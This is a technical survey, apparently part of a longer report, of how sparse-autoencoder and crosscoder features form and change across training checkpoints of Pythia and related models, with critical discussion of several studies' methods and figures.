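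So if someone fitted one SAE at step 10,000 and another at step 20,000, more than half of the features might have no counterpart even if the network had not changed. The unmatched features can still be meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation had a detection score of 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to fragments inside longer words.

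Disagreement between seeds depends heavily on the SAE's settings. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable across seeds when the SAE kept 64 features active per token, 56% when it kept 128, and almost none when it kept 256.

The GPT-2 experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the disagreement is less serious than these figures imply. Removing unstable features, which rarely recurred, did much less damage to GPT-2's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Together, the unstable features also spanned much the same subspace in every SAE. Different SAEs may therefore divide the same region of activation space in different ways. A comparison of checkpoints could then show many features being replaced when only the way the SAEs divided that region had changed.

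### One dictionary for many checkpoints

A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by fitting one dictionary to all the checkpoints at once. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced crosscoders to follow features across layers and between models. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) adapted them to checkpoints.

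Let $a^{\theta}(x)$ be the activations that checkpoint $\theta$ produces for a token $x$ in its context. The crosscoder computes

$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\theta} W_{enc}^{\theta}\,a^{\theta}(x) + b_{enc}\Big), \qquad \hat{a}^{\theta}(x) = W_{dec}^{\theta}\,f(x) + b_{dec}^{\theta}$$

where $\sigma$ sets weak values to zero. Each checkpoint has its own encoder and decoder, but all of them share a single list of feature strengths, $f(x)$. What identifies a feature is therefore the set of tokens on which it fires. Its decoder direction can change from one checkpoint to the next while its index stays the same.

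Training minimizes

$$\sum_{\theta}\lVert a^{\theta}(x) - \hat{a}^{\theta}(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_{\theta}\sum_i \Omega\big(f_i(x)\,\lVert W_{dec,i}^{\theta}\rVert\big)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error at every checkpoint. In the second term, $\Omega$ roughly counts the active features, and $\lVert W_{dec,i}^{\theta}\rVert$ is the decoder norm, the length of feature $i$'s decoder direction at checkpoint $\theta$.

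A crosscoder can lower its loss by shrinking a feature's decoder norm at checkpoints where the feature is absent. Suppose a model represents legal prose at a late checkpoint but not at an early one, and the feature has strength 2 on some passage. At the late checkpoint, a decoder vector of length 1 adds 2 units to the reconstruction in the right direction. At the early checkpoint, the same vector would add 2 units that the activations don't contain, which would raise the squared error by 4 and add a sparsity penalty. Setting the early norm to zero avoids both increases in the loss.

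To check that the decoder norm indicates how strongly a feature is present, Ge and colleagues trained linear probes at each checkpoint to predict whether a crosscoder feature would fire. The correlation between probe error and decoder norm averaged −0.867 across features, with a standard deviation of 0.153. So where a feature's norm was large, a linear probe could usually detect the feature from that checkpoint's activations. The labels for this test came from the shared feature strengths, which depend on every checkpoint, including the last. The probes therefore show how well an early checkpoint separates the tokens on which the shared feature fires. The early model's activations may also encode other distinctions that this test would miss.

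Only the shape of a norm curve is meaningful. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) explains that, for its own crosscoder, multiplying a feature's norms at all checkpoints by the same factor and rescaling its strengths to compensate doesn't change the fit. Ge and colleagues rescale each feature's norms to a maximum of 1 in their plots.

### What happens around step 1,000

Ge and colleagues fitted crosscoders to a middle layer of Pythia-160M and of Pythia-6.9B. For each model, they used 32 of the 154 checkpoints: all 20 from before step 10,000 and 12 later ones. Their largest dictionary for the small model had 98,304 features, and the one for the large model had 32,768. At each checkpoint, the crosscoder reconstructed activations about as well as an SAE fitted to that checkpoint alone.

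Most of the features fell into two groups. *Initialization features* exist in the random network before training. They weaken suddenly and recover around step 128, then gradually fade. *Emergent features* mostly begin to form around step 1,000 and peak at widely varying times afterwards. Some rise abruptly and others slowly.

The initialization features are probably the same kind of single-word feature that Heap and colleagues found in random transformers. Ge and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because most features in the first two layers of Pythia-160M, which are closest to the word embeddings, date from initialization.

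Step 1,000 corresponds to about 2.1 billion tokens. The neighbouring checkpoints are at steps 512 and 2,000, so the change could have started well before or after step 1,000. Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which would be about steps 1,200 to 2,400 in Pythia. The two changes are too close together to tell from these checkpoints which came first.

Once formed, most emergent features stayed above a minimum norm for more than 60% of the checkpoints. Because 11 of the 32 checkpoints come before step 1,000, a feature that formed at step 1,000 and never faded would cover only 21 checkpoints, or 66%. A feature that formed then and lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints was therefore present at almost every checkpoint from its formation onward. The lifetimes are rougher evidence than the shapes of the curves, because the minimum was a fixed norm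 of 0.3 and the scale of the norms is partly arbitrary.

Ge and colleagues also compared each emergent feature's decoder direction at every pair of checkpoints. Directions from before step 1,000 were nearly perpendicular to those from after it. From then on, the directions rotated slowly, and at the end of training they still resembled those from just after step 1,000.

This sharp turn is partly what one would expect if the features were new. The crosscoder's design leaves a small decoder vector even at checkpoints where a feature is inactive, and that vector may point almost anywhere. Two unrelated directions in a 768-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular. The result is therefore good evidence that emergent features did not simply grow along existing directions, but weaker evidence that a working feature changed direction.

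### Simple features tend to come first

To test whether complex features form later, Ge and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 randomly chosen emergent features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a theme across varied contexts). Features that peaked later tended to have higher ratings, but the correlation was only 0.309, so the timing of the peak accounts for about a tenth of the variation in complexity. The correlation is also based on when features peak, which can be long after they first appear.

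In the larger model, the team used simple rules to pick out three kinds of feature:

- *Previous-token features* fire after a particular token, whatever the current token is. They arose around steps 1,000 to 5,000.
- *Induction features* fire on the second A in a pattern like "A B … A B", but not on the first. They mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000.
- *Context-sensitive features* fire densely within specific kinds of passage. They arose over about the same range as the induction features.

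The order agrees with how the induction circuit works, since an induction head needs information from a previous-token head. But it is unclear why most induction features would appear after step 10,000 if induction heads exist by about step 2,400.

Part of the answer may be that a crosscoder sometimes splits one concept into several features that are active one after another during training. Ge and colleagues found three features in Pythia-160M that fired on long repeated passages, each during a separate stretch of training. Larger dictionaries divided the concept into more features. Yet at every checkpoint after step 2,000, almost exactly one feature for repeated text was active, which is consistent with the timing of the heads. Some of the late induction features in the 6.9-billion-parameter model could also be replacements for earlier ones, though the evidence for splitting comes from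 the smaller model.

Splitting was rare and mostly affected features that fire often. It still matters for inspection because it can look as though a concept has disappeared and a new one has formed. Ge and colleagues suggest that the model is refining the conditions under which the feature fires, and that the crosscoder eventually gives the refined version its own entry.

They also tested which features affect behaviour. In one task, the model had to choose "are" over "is" after "The teachers near the desk". The team compared each sentence with a copy in which the subject had the opposite number, and estimated a feature's contribution as

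$$\text{attribution}_i = \big(f_i(x) - f_i(\tilde{x})\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the altered sentence and $m$ is the model's preference for the correct verb. The first factor is how much the feature's strength differs between the sentences, and the second is how sensitive the preference is to that feature. In practice, the team averaged the second factor over ten points between the two sentences.

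Features for plural nouns contributed first. Features that mark phrases such as "near the desk", or the ends of such phrases, appeared later, and three of them were each the largest contributor at different times. Removing a few dozen of the top features disrupted the behaviour, whereas removing random features had far less effect. On the task with John and Mary, removing the top features again seriously reduced performance, but keeping only those features did not restore it, so much of what the model needs for that task lay outside the identified features.

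### First word statistics, then features

The loss falls fastest in the early steps, before most features form. Ge and colleagues propose that the model learns simple statistics of the text during these steps.

A unigram distribution gives the frequency of each token, and a bigram distribution gives its frequency after a particular token. A model that used only bigram frequencies would make the same prediction after every "New", whether the text was about cities or cars. The team measured how far Pythia's predictions were from the true unigram and bigram distributions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Both divergences quickly fell to low values early in training. Meanwhile, the loss approached the lowest value a model could reach with these statistics alone.

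*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* had found a similar first stage in a much smaller model. An earlier experiment shows that Pythia continues to learn such statistics later in training. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) generated artificial text from the unigram and bigram frequencies in Pythia's training data and measured how Pythia-12B's predictions improved as the model read more of each sequence. Context improved predictions somewhat on unigram text by step 1,000, but on bigram text only after step 8,000. The model therefore matches the average bigram distribution early in training, but learns to use context to recognize text that consists only of bigrams much later.

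The features present at initialization may help explain the two stages. A model needs only the current token to predict from bigrams, and even a random network preserves that information. It can therefore reduce its loss substantially by learning what to output for each token, without building new features in its middle layers. The readout also changes during this period and may account for some of the early improvement. Once the model has learned the bigram statistics, reducing the loss further requires information about the wider context, and therefore features the random network didn't have. This account fits the timing, but Ge and colleagues did not test it by intervening in training, for example by changing the bigram statistics to see whether the turning point moved.

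### Do features become more entangled?

If young networks are easier to read because they have packed fewer features into the same space, superposition should increase as training continues. Ge and colleagues tracked it with a formula from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which assigns each feature a share of a dimension:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

Here $W_i$ is the feature's direction, $\hat{W}_i$ is the same direction scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features, including $i$ itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has $D_i = 1$. Two unit vectors that point in opposite directions, such as (1, 0) and (−1, 0), each have

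$$D = \frac{1}{1 + 1} = \frac{1}{2}$$

because they share one dimension between them.

The sum of the shares shows how evenly the features use the available space. It can't exceed the number of dimensions, and it drops when features crowd together. French, code and legal prose, at 120 degrees to one another in two dimensions, get 2/3 each, for a total of 2, the maximum. If the three directions were only 30 degrees apart, the middle one would get 0.4 and the outer ones 0.5 each, for a total of 1.4.

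In both Pythia models, the total fell and then rose around the turning point. In Pythia-160M, with the largest dictionary, it eventually reached about 70% of the available dimensions. The share was lower in Pythia-6.9B, probably because its dictionary was too small. Ge and colleagues think the dip occurs because initialization features are squeezed together to make room for emergent ones, which then spread out over the space.

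This gives only partial support to the idea that features become more entangled. Emergent features join initialization features that fade gradually, so more features probably share the layer after step 1,000 than before. But by this measure, crowding was worst near the turn and then eased. A high total also doesn't mean there is little superposition, because a layer with a few separate features can have the same total as one with many well-spaced features that overlap. For example, in a two-dimensional layer, two features at right angles and three at 120 degrees both add up to 2, but only the three involve superposition.

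In modular arithmetic, a different measure moved in the opposite direction to what the entanglement hypothesis predicts. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used an SAE to estimate a layer's number of *effective features*:

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big)$$

where $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the total activation. Four features with equal shares give $F = 4$. If one of them takes 97% and the others 1% each, $F$ is about 1.2. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition.

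Researchers trained a small network to add numbers modulo 53 and found that the number of effective features fell sharply when the network began to generalize. They suggest that the network had been storing memorized answers in many overlapping features, which it then replaced with a compact algorithm. They describe the finding as exploratory. The count also depends on the size of the dictionary, so only measurements made with identical settings can be compared safely. The contrast with Pythia is still plausible, because a network with a single task can discard features once it finds a general rule, whereas a language model always has more to learn.

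### When a feature starts to matter

A feature can be present without affecting the behaviour under study. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used crosscoders to estimate when features become causally important. They compared three checkpoints at a time from models with about a billion parameters and tested subject–verb agreement with grammatical minimal pairs.

For each feature, they estimated the indirect effect, which is how much removing the feature shifts the model towards the wrong verb:

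$$m = \log p(\text{wrong}) - \log p(\text{correct}), \qquad \text{IE} = m_{\text{removed}} - m_{\text{intact}}$$

If $m$ rises from −2 to −1.5 when the feature is gone, its indirect effect is 0.5. The relative indirect effect (RelIE) at checkpoint $c$ is that checkpoint's share of the total:

$$\text{RelIE}_c = \frac{|\text{IE}_c|}{\sum_{c'}|\text{IE}_{c'}|}$$

A feature with effects of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 at three checkpoints has the same three numbers as its RelIE scores. Here are five features from Pythia-1B, with checkpoints labelled by the number of training tokens:

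| What the feature detects | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The word piece "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Features for specific word pieces mattered most at the first checkpoint, and features for grammatical categories mattered more later. These token counts correspond to roughly steps 512, 2,000 and 143,000, so the first two checkpoints fall on either side of Ge and colleagues' turning point. The two studies used different models, dictionaries and definitions of importance, but both show a shift from single tokens to broader categories.

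Agreement accuracy rose from about 50% to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, then stayed nearly level, but the features behind it kept changing. Many of the most important features mattered at both 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, while others mattered almost only at one of them. The attention heads studied in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* changed roles in a similar way.

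RelIE is a share, so it shows when a feature mattered most but not whether it ever mattered much, and Bayazit and colleagues had to exclude features with small effects from their plots. It also uses absolute values, so a feature that first hurt the correct answer and later helped it can have the same scores as one that helped throughout. The team estimated the effects from gradients instead of removing each feature in turn. They acknowledge that such estimates don't guarantee a causal relationship, though earlier work found that the estimates correlate strongly with causal effects.

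### How readable are the earliest features?

Bayazit and colleagues report that features from very early checkpoints are particularly hard to interpret. Inaba, Inui and colleagues (*How LLMs Learn*, 2025) found the same in a Japanese–English model with 1.8 billion parameters. They fitted a separate SAE at each of six checkpoints, from step 10 to step 988,240. To avoid matching features between SAEs, they compared only the proportions of different kinds of feature.

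Among the first 100 features of each SAE, which were sorted by hand, the share that were uninterpretable fell steadily through training. Features for specific tokens became more common up to the middle of training, and features for concepts increased after that. At step 100, features fired on seemingly unrelated fragments of text. At step 10,000, one fired on the English word "known" and another on the Japanese word for "equipment". By the end, a single feature responded to definitions of terms in both languages.

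When all the features were automatically classified by language, they showed a related sequence of changes. At first, most features were mixed, meaning they fired on both languages, but only because they fired on almost random tokens. Features for one language then became more common. Late in training, the share of mixed features rose again, and this time they captured meanings common to the two languages. The earliest and latest checkpoints would have looked alike if compared only by their share of mixed features.

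Bayazit and colleagues saw a similar development in BLOOM, a multilingual model. Early on, it had a feature that detected the main verb only in English sentences, and most of the features shared across languages detected punctuation. Later, more of the important features were shared, especially among languages written in the Latin script. Most of the features Hindi shared with other languages still detected punctuation or brackets.

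These findings seem to conflict with Ge and colleagues' finding of features at initialization, and with another study of Pythia, *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which found that features for single tokens were usually present from the first checkpoint. The results may differ partly because the studies define a readable feature differently, and partly because they examine different layers. Xu and colleagues' main results come from layer 4 of Pythia-410M, whereas Inaba and colleagues examined the middle of a 24-layer model. The findings could all be true if an early dictionary contains some clear word detectors among a lot of noise.

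### Meanings settle before directions

Xu and colleagues trained a series of SAEs, starting each one from the weights of the one before. This kept the features' indices roughly aligned and cut the training needed for each later SAE by more than 95%. The method could make features look more continuous than they are, because each SAE starts with the features the previous one learned. Xu and colleagues compared these SAEs with conventionally trained ones and concluded that the convergence they saw was not just a product of the method.

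They followed 256 features through training. Some fired on the same token throughout, some switched from one meaning to another, and some began as noise and became coherent. To measure how gradually this happened, they took the 25 passages that most strongly activated a feature in the finished model. At each checkpoint, they compared how similar the model's activations were across those passages with how similar they were across random passages.

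Scores for single-token features were generally high from the start, while scores for concepts began lower and rose gradually. Like restricted loss in the addition network, this measure is based on what the model had learned by the end of training, so it would miss a grouping that formed earlier and then disappeared.

Xu and colleagues also compared each feature's decoder direction during training with its final direction. The similarity was low at first, rose quickly in the middle of training and levelled off late. Many directions kept changing after the features had acquired a stable meaning, so the same label was accurate at two checkpoints with different vectors.

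A description such as "this feature fires on words about user authentication" may remain true after the direction used to detect the feature has become outdated. An engineer who saved that direction at an intermediate checkpoint and used it to monitor the finished model might miss many cases, even though the model still had the feature. Refitting the direction would fix this, and the description could stay the same.

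### How general the turning point is

Ge and colleagues' main results come from one family of models, but they repeated parts of the analysis under other conditions. They found the same turning point in two more Pythia-160M runs with different random seeds, with a crosscoder fitted on educational web pages, and with a crosscoder that used 16 checkpoints instead of 32.

Emergent features also began to rise around step 1,000 in a GPT-2 model from Stanford, but its initialization features peaked later than Pythia's. Ge and colleagues attribute the later peak to the way GPT-2 encodes word position, which dominates its activations at first. They could not test for the early transition in OLMo or BLOOM because neither has early enough checkpoints.

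The turning point comes at a similar step in GPT-2 and Pythia, but after different amounts of data. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) gives a batch size of about half a million tokens for GPT-2 models of this kind, a quarter of Pythia's. Step 1,000 would then come after about 0.5 billion tokens in GPT-2 and 2.1 billion in Pythia. The turning point may depend more on the number of weight updates, or on the schedule that sets their size, than on the amount of training text. Two model families are too few to tell, so a rule such as "inspect the model at 2 billion tokens" would be premature.

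The behavioural tests were also simple, covering verb agreement, repeated patterns and the choice between two names, partly because Pythia models can't do tasks much harder than these. The features behind planning or deception, if a larger model has them, might form on a very different schedule.

The dictionaries are another source of error. A crosscoder gives features consistent indices within one dictionary, but a second crosscoder trained with a different seed might learn partly different features. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues compared different models and found that features exclusive to one model tended to be polysemantic and to fire often, which made them hard to interpret. If crosscoders fitted to checkpoints behave the same way, they may be worst at describing features that appear only briefly, which are the ones that would interest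 an auditor most.

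## Which early features last to the end of training

Most of Pythia's features begin to form around step 1,000, but many of those present at that point do not survive. Inspecting a model early would be more useful if it were possible to tell which features will last. A May 2026 study tries to do this for Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M by recording when each feature first appears, how long it lasts and when it disappears. It concludes that about 50 features in each model form early, persist, and support much of what the model learns later. There is reasonable evidence that such features exist, but much less that the model depends on them.

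### Tracking features by when they fire

The team fitted a separate SAE to each of four layers in each model at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. They then matched features between neighbouring checkpoints, counting two features as the same if their activations on a shared set of tokens had a correlation of at least 0.5.

Suppose a feature fires with equal strength on 10 of 1,000 tokens, and a feature from the next checkpoint also fires on 10. If they share six tokens, their correlation is 0.60 and the study counts them as one surviving feature. If they share five, the correlation is 0.49 and the study counts the first feature as lost and the second as new.

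A feature counts as active only if it fires on at least 0.5% of tokens. This threshold is high, because in an SAE with about 49,000 features and 32 active at a time, the average feature fires on only 0.065% of tokens. In the GPT-2 experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues, even the features that recurred reliably across SAEs fired on an average of 0.44% of tokens. The life histories therefore describe unusually common features. A feature for one rare topic, which might interest an auditor more, would usually be missing from the records.

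The study also arranges features in a hierarchy, based on how much of one feature's activity falls inside another's:

$$s(u,v) = \frac{|T_u \cap T_v|}{|T_v|}$$

Here $T_u$ and $T_v$ are the sets of tokens on which features $u$ and $v$ fire. If $u$ fires on 50 tokens, $v$ fires on 10, and the two sets share nine tokens, then $s$ is 0.9 and $v$ probably belongs under $u$. A feature's containment index is the number of features below it in the hierarchy. Features with an index of 10 or more are roots, and those with an index of zero are leaves.

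To exclude chance overlaps, the team also requires a "lift" above 2. Lift normally compares the overlap with what unrelated features would show. If $u$ fires on 5% of a sample of 1,000 tokens, an overlap of 0.9 gives a lift of 0.9/0.05 = 18. The paper's formula also divides by the share of tokens on which $v$ fires, which gives 1,800. Two unrelated features of the same sizes would then score about 100, so the test would exclude almost nothing. The hierarchy then relies on the study's other checks, which include a threshold for $s$ that limits the number of links expected by chance.

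Features linked in this hierarchy need not have related meanings. One root in Pythia-160M fires on sentence openers such as "Although", "Despite" and "However", but one of the 243 features below it responds to past-tense verbs in narratives. Under the lasting features, 99.6% of links join features that share fewer than half of their top eight tokens.

### A burst of change, then about 50 lasting features

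The study reports that features appear, disappear and reorganize about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. The crosscoder findings agree that change is faster early on, but the factor of 40 depends partly on the spacing of the checkpoints. The interval from step 40,000 to step 80,000 is 40 times as long as the interval from step 0 to step 1,000. If imperfect matching caused the same number of features to be wrongly counted as new in both intervals, the rate of these errors per step would be 40 times higher in the earlier one. Long intervals also miss features that form and vanish between two checkpoints.

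The raw counts still show a burst of feature births early in training. In Pythia-160M, newly born features accounted for about 1.29 million firings in the first phase, 154,000 in the second and 91,000 in the third. Feature deaths were less concentrated at the start.

The team calls a feature a carrier if it is a root and its lineage is stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. They found 51 carriers in Pythia-160M, 73% of which were present by step 1,000, and 49 in Pythia-410M, 59% of which were present by then. Features that were broader at that point were much more likely to survive. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the broadest quarter of features born by step 1,000 reached the end of training, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest quarter.

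Carriers appear early partly because of how they are defined. A feature that first appears at step 80,000 can be present in only three of the six checkpoints, which is too few to count as a carrier, however important the feature becomes. The study presents stricter thresholds as further support, because the share of carriers present by step 1,000 rises to 86% when a carrier must appear in five checkpoints and to 100% when it must appear in all six. But the 100% figure is guaranteed, because step 1,000 is one of the six checkpoints.

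Some carriers may have existed in a weak form before training began. Of the 37 carriers present in Pythia-160M by step 1,000, the paper reports that 35% were already weakly active in the untrained model, but a table in the same appendix gives 54%.

### Removing the carriers

Ablating one feature at a time revealed no difference between roots, leaves and the features in between, so the team removed whole groups across several layers at once. Removing all 51 carriers from Pythia-160M raised the loss by 1.00 nats, which divides the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about 2.7. The team reported that this increase was about 91 times the increase from removing an equal number of roots that were not carriers. When a ratio is that large, the smaller increase is usually close to zero, so small errors in it change the ratio a great deal.

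In Pythia-160M, the confidence intervals for carriers and comparison roots overlap, so the results are only weak evidence of a difference. The evidence is stronger in Pythia-410M, where the gap reappeared in every repeat of the analysis. But removing leaves from Pythia-410M did more damage than removing the comparison roots, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a feature's importance comes from its place in the hierarchy.

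A separate test in Pythia-410M compared the broad features found at step 1,000 with specialized features from the end of training. The early features had over six times as much effect per feature on the residual stream in layers 4 and 17, only slightly more in layer 23, and less than half as much in layer 11.

The study's most surprising result concerns which carriers matter. The team had a language model label all 51 carriers in Pythia-160M from their top tokens, then split them by how confident the labels were:

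| Carriers removed | Number | Increase in loss (nats) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High- or medium-confidence labels | 32 | 0.001 | −0.31 to 0.17 |
| Low-confidence labels or apparent noise | 19 | 0.91 | 0.06 to 2.55 |

The first group includes features for discourse markers and word endings. Many features in the second group respond to fragments of characters. Pythia's tokenizer works on bytes, so it can split a rare character, such as a Chinese one, across several tokens. Each piece is meaningless by itself and appears as a replacement symbol.

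The study argues that its result holds even without these byte-boundary features. The other 32 features do last, but removing them barely affected the model's performance, so the claim that lasting features support the model does not hold without the byte-boundary features. The effects of removing features need not be additive, so those 32 might matter more when the byte-boundary features are also missing, but the experiment gives no direct evidence of that.

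"Uninterpretable" may also be the wrong word for the second group. A second language model labelled 20 of the carriers without seeing the first model's labels. The first model had called one feature noise, with low confidence, but the second confidently described it as a detector of encoding-error characters. All eight of the feature's top tokens were replacement symbols, so it is easy to describe, though it has little to do with language.

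This seems to conflict with Bayazit and colleagues' finding that low-level features in Pythia-1B faded while grammar detectors grew stronger. But they measured the effect on subject–verb agreement, where byte fragments hardly matter. The carrier study measured the loss on general text, where a model that can't reassemble split characters would make many errors.

### Firing patterns settle before directions

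The study reports that what a carrier responds to settles much earlier than the direction that represents it. To measure this, the team compared each carrier at neighbouring checkpoints in two ways:

$$\text{change in firing} = 1 - r, \qquad \text{change in direction} = 1 - \cos(d_t, d_{t+1})$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two firing patterns and $d_t$ is the decoder direction at checkpoint $t$. By step 1,000, the change in firing had come within 5% of its value at the end of training. The change in direction kept shrinking throughout the run. The study interprets this as two phases: early training selects which patterns the model will keep detecting, and later training adjusts how it represents them.

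The comparison is biased toward that conclusion because the team matched features by their firing patterns. A feature whose firing changed too much would no longer have matched and would have dropped out, while one whose direction changed as much could stay. One appendix also lists a steadily sharpening decoder among the criteria for carriers, which would make slow change in direction part of the definition.

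Xu and colleagues found that features' directions keep moving after their meanings have settled. This finding didn't depend on matching firing patterns, so it is better evidence, though for a weaker version of the claim. But they also found that features for concepts form gradually, so early settling may be typical of common, broadly firing features rather than of features in general.

### Predicting carriers at step 1,000

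The study's proposal for an early audit window depends on whether the features that will last are already recognizable at step 1,000. If they are, an inspector could examine them then and use them as reference points for later checkpoints.

A logistic regression on six properties of each feature at step 1,000 predicted which features would become carriers. The strongest predictors were how widely a feature's firing was spread and its containment index. The AUROC was 0.80 for Pythia-160M and 0.83 for Pythia-410M, so the regression ranked a future carrier above a randomly chosen non-carrier about four times in five.

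That is well above chance, but the features an inspector wants are so rare that the resulting list would contain mostly false alarms. Pythia-160M had 3,198 active features at step 1,000, and only 37 of them became carriers:

| Top-ranked features inspected | Future carriers found | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 4 | 10.8% |
| 74 | 5 | 6.8% |
| 185 | 11 | 5.9% |
| 370 | 17 | 4.6% |

Someone who examined 370 features would find fewer than half of the 37. The other 14 carriers had not formed by step 1,000, so no ranking at that step could include them.

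The forecast is also partly circular. Carriers have to be roots, roots tend to fire broadly, and a feature that keeps its firing pattern stays broad. A feature that is broad at step 1,000 is therefore more likely to meet the definition of a carrier, even if breadth doesn't affect how long features last.

Two reporting problems make the result harder to trust. The paper lists the six properties twice, and the lists only partly match. It also reports an AUROC of 0.76 on layer 11 of Pythia-160M for a classifier trained only on other layers. But layer 11 has no carriers, and an AUROC can't be computed without at least one.

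Timing is a further problem for an audit at step 1,000. According to *Learning to Read Out*, Pythia's readout reorganizes between about steps 512 and 1,600, so the audit would fall in the middle of a major change. The study has no other checkpoint before step 10,000 to show how sensitive the forecast is to the exact step.

### Lasting in the model, or easy for an SAE to find?

A feature is counted as surviving in these records only if two separately trained SAEs both find it. The surviving features could therefore be the ones that SAEs find most reliably, and many others could also persist in the model but be missed by one of the SAEs.

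This could also explain the ablation gap. Gerasimov and colleagues found that, in GPT-2, features that recur across SAEs carry most of the signal relevant to predictions. Removing a group selected for being found repeatedly would then harm predictions more than removing an ordinary group of roots, even if both had lasted equally long in the model.

This is a serious concern because the carrier study trained its SAEs on so few tokens. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* classified features in Pythia-70M as stable or unstable across seeds, leaving out those that recurred in only some seeds. Of the classified features, 15% were stable after the SAEs had trained on 50 million tokens, and 76% were stable after a billion. The carrier study reports 128,000 tokens as its standard amount of SAE training, about 1/400 of the 50 million. An average feature would have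 been active on only about 80 of those 128,000 tokens.

The same paper used six statistics of a single SAE to predict which features would recur across seeds. The AUROC was 0.85 for Pythia-160M and 0.83 for Pythia-410M, close to the accuracy of the carrier forecast. The best predictor was how closely a feature's direction resembled those of its neighbours. Firing frequency alone had an AUROC of only about 0.57, so ease of discovery may not fully explain why broad features last.

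In the carrier study's controls, using other random starts changed the number of carriers by at most 12%, and features that were broad at birth always made up at least 70% of carriers. An SAE with more training also reproduced the basic pattern. These checks show that the method finds about the same number of carriers each time, but not that it finds the same features. A stronger test would fit several SAEs at every checkpoint and compare carriers with roots that recur equally often across those SAEs.

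### The layer that lost its features

None of Pythia-160M's carriers are in layer 11, its last layer. The cause seems to be a change in the model itself. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the number of active features in this layer fell from 612 to 39, and the remaining features fired on every token. At the end of training, replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction did more damage than replacing them with their average. Training the SAE ten times as much raised the number of active features only from 37 to 38.

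The effective rank of the activations, roughly the number of directions over which they spread, had fallen from 84 at step 80,000 to 13 at the end of training. Low rank can't be the whole explanation, because layer 11 of Pythia-410M ended with a rank of only 6 and its SAE still worked. The study also points to two other changes: a few very large activations disappeared in Pythia-160M, and the remaining variation moved into directions that the readout uses.

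Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, had already seen a similar abrupt change. Late in training, the last-layer activations of Pythia models with 160 million parameters or fewer came to point in very similar directions, and performance fell at about the same time. They attributed this to a hidden dimension too small for the readout to express the full range of next-token predictions. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) complicates that explanation, finding that a model's readout can lose much of its effective rank without any rise in the loss.

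According to the carrier study, Pythia-160M's validation loss kept falling during the collapse, so only an inspection of the model's internals could detect it. But Godey and colleagues found that the model's loss rose late in training. Its accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, fell from 79.6% at its best checkpoint to 73.4% at the end. Ordinary tests may therefore have been enough to reveal a problem.

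The collapse also inflates one of the study's main figures, that carriers had "recruited" 64% of all active features by the end of training. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the share of Pythia-160M's active features in the carriers' hierarchy jumped from 45% to 62%, mostly because the total number of active features fell by 820, with 573 of those losses in layer 11. The hierarchy itself gained only 19 features. Pythia-410M had no such collapse, and its share still rose from 23% to 53%, so some of the growth is probably real.

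### Similar patterns in other networks

The same group had reported a similar scaffold of early features in image classifiers. *Scaffolded representation learning in deep networks* covers 55 training runs, three architecture families and two datasets. It finds that networks learn general features first, then features for groups of related classes, then features for single classes. This extends the pattern beyond language, but it is not an independent replication.

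The closest independent evidence comes from a vision transformer studied by Järve and colleagues. Some features from its early layers lasted through much of training, while features that appeared early in the middle and deep layers tended to be short-lived. Pythia-160M's carriers are distributed similarly, with 29 in layer 2, 16 in layer 5 and 6 in layer 8. In the vision transformer, 8% of the features analysed from epoch 1 were specific to one class, compared with 33% at epoch 300, which also fits a progression from general to specific. Järve and colleagues did not test whether the long-lived features were especially important to the network.

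The extra training runs in *PolyPythias* (2025) would allow a more direct replication. If carriers reflect how language models develop, features with similar firing patterns should appear early and persist in models trained from different random seeds. Ablating these features would show whether the byte-boundary features are always the ones that matter.

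## Single neurons in language models across checkpoints

Studying neurons directly avoids one difficulty with the lasting features in Pythia, because it doesn't require fitting a second network at each checkpoint, and neuron 500 of layer 3 is the same neuron throughout training. It also allows a comparison with image classifiers, whose units became harder to interpret after the first epoch. No one seems to have repeated that measurement directly on a language model. The closest studies don't show a similar decline, but they measure other things, and most start too late in training to detect an early peak.

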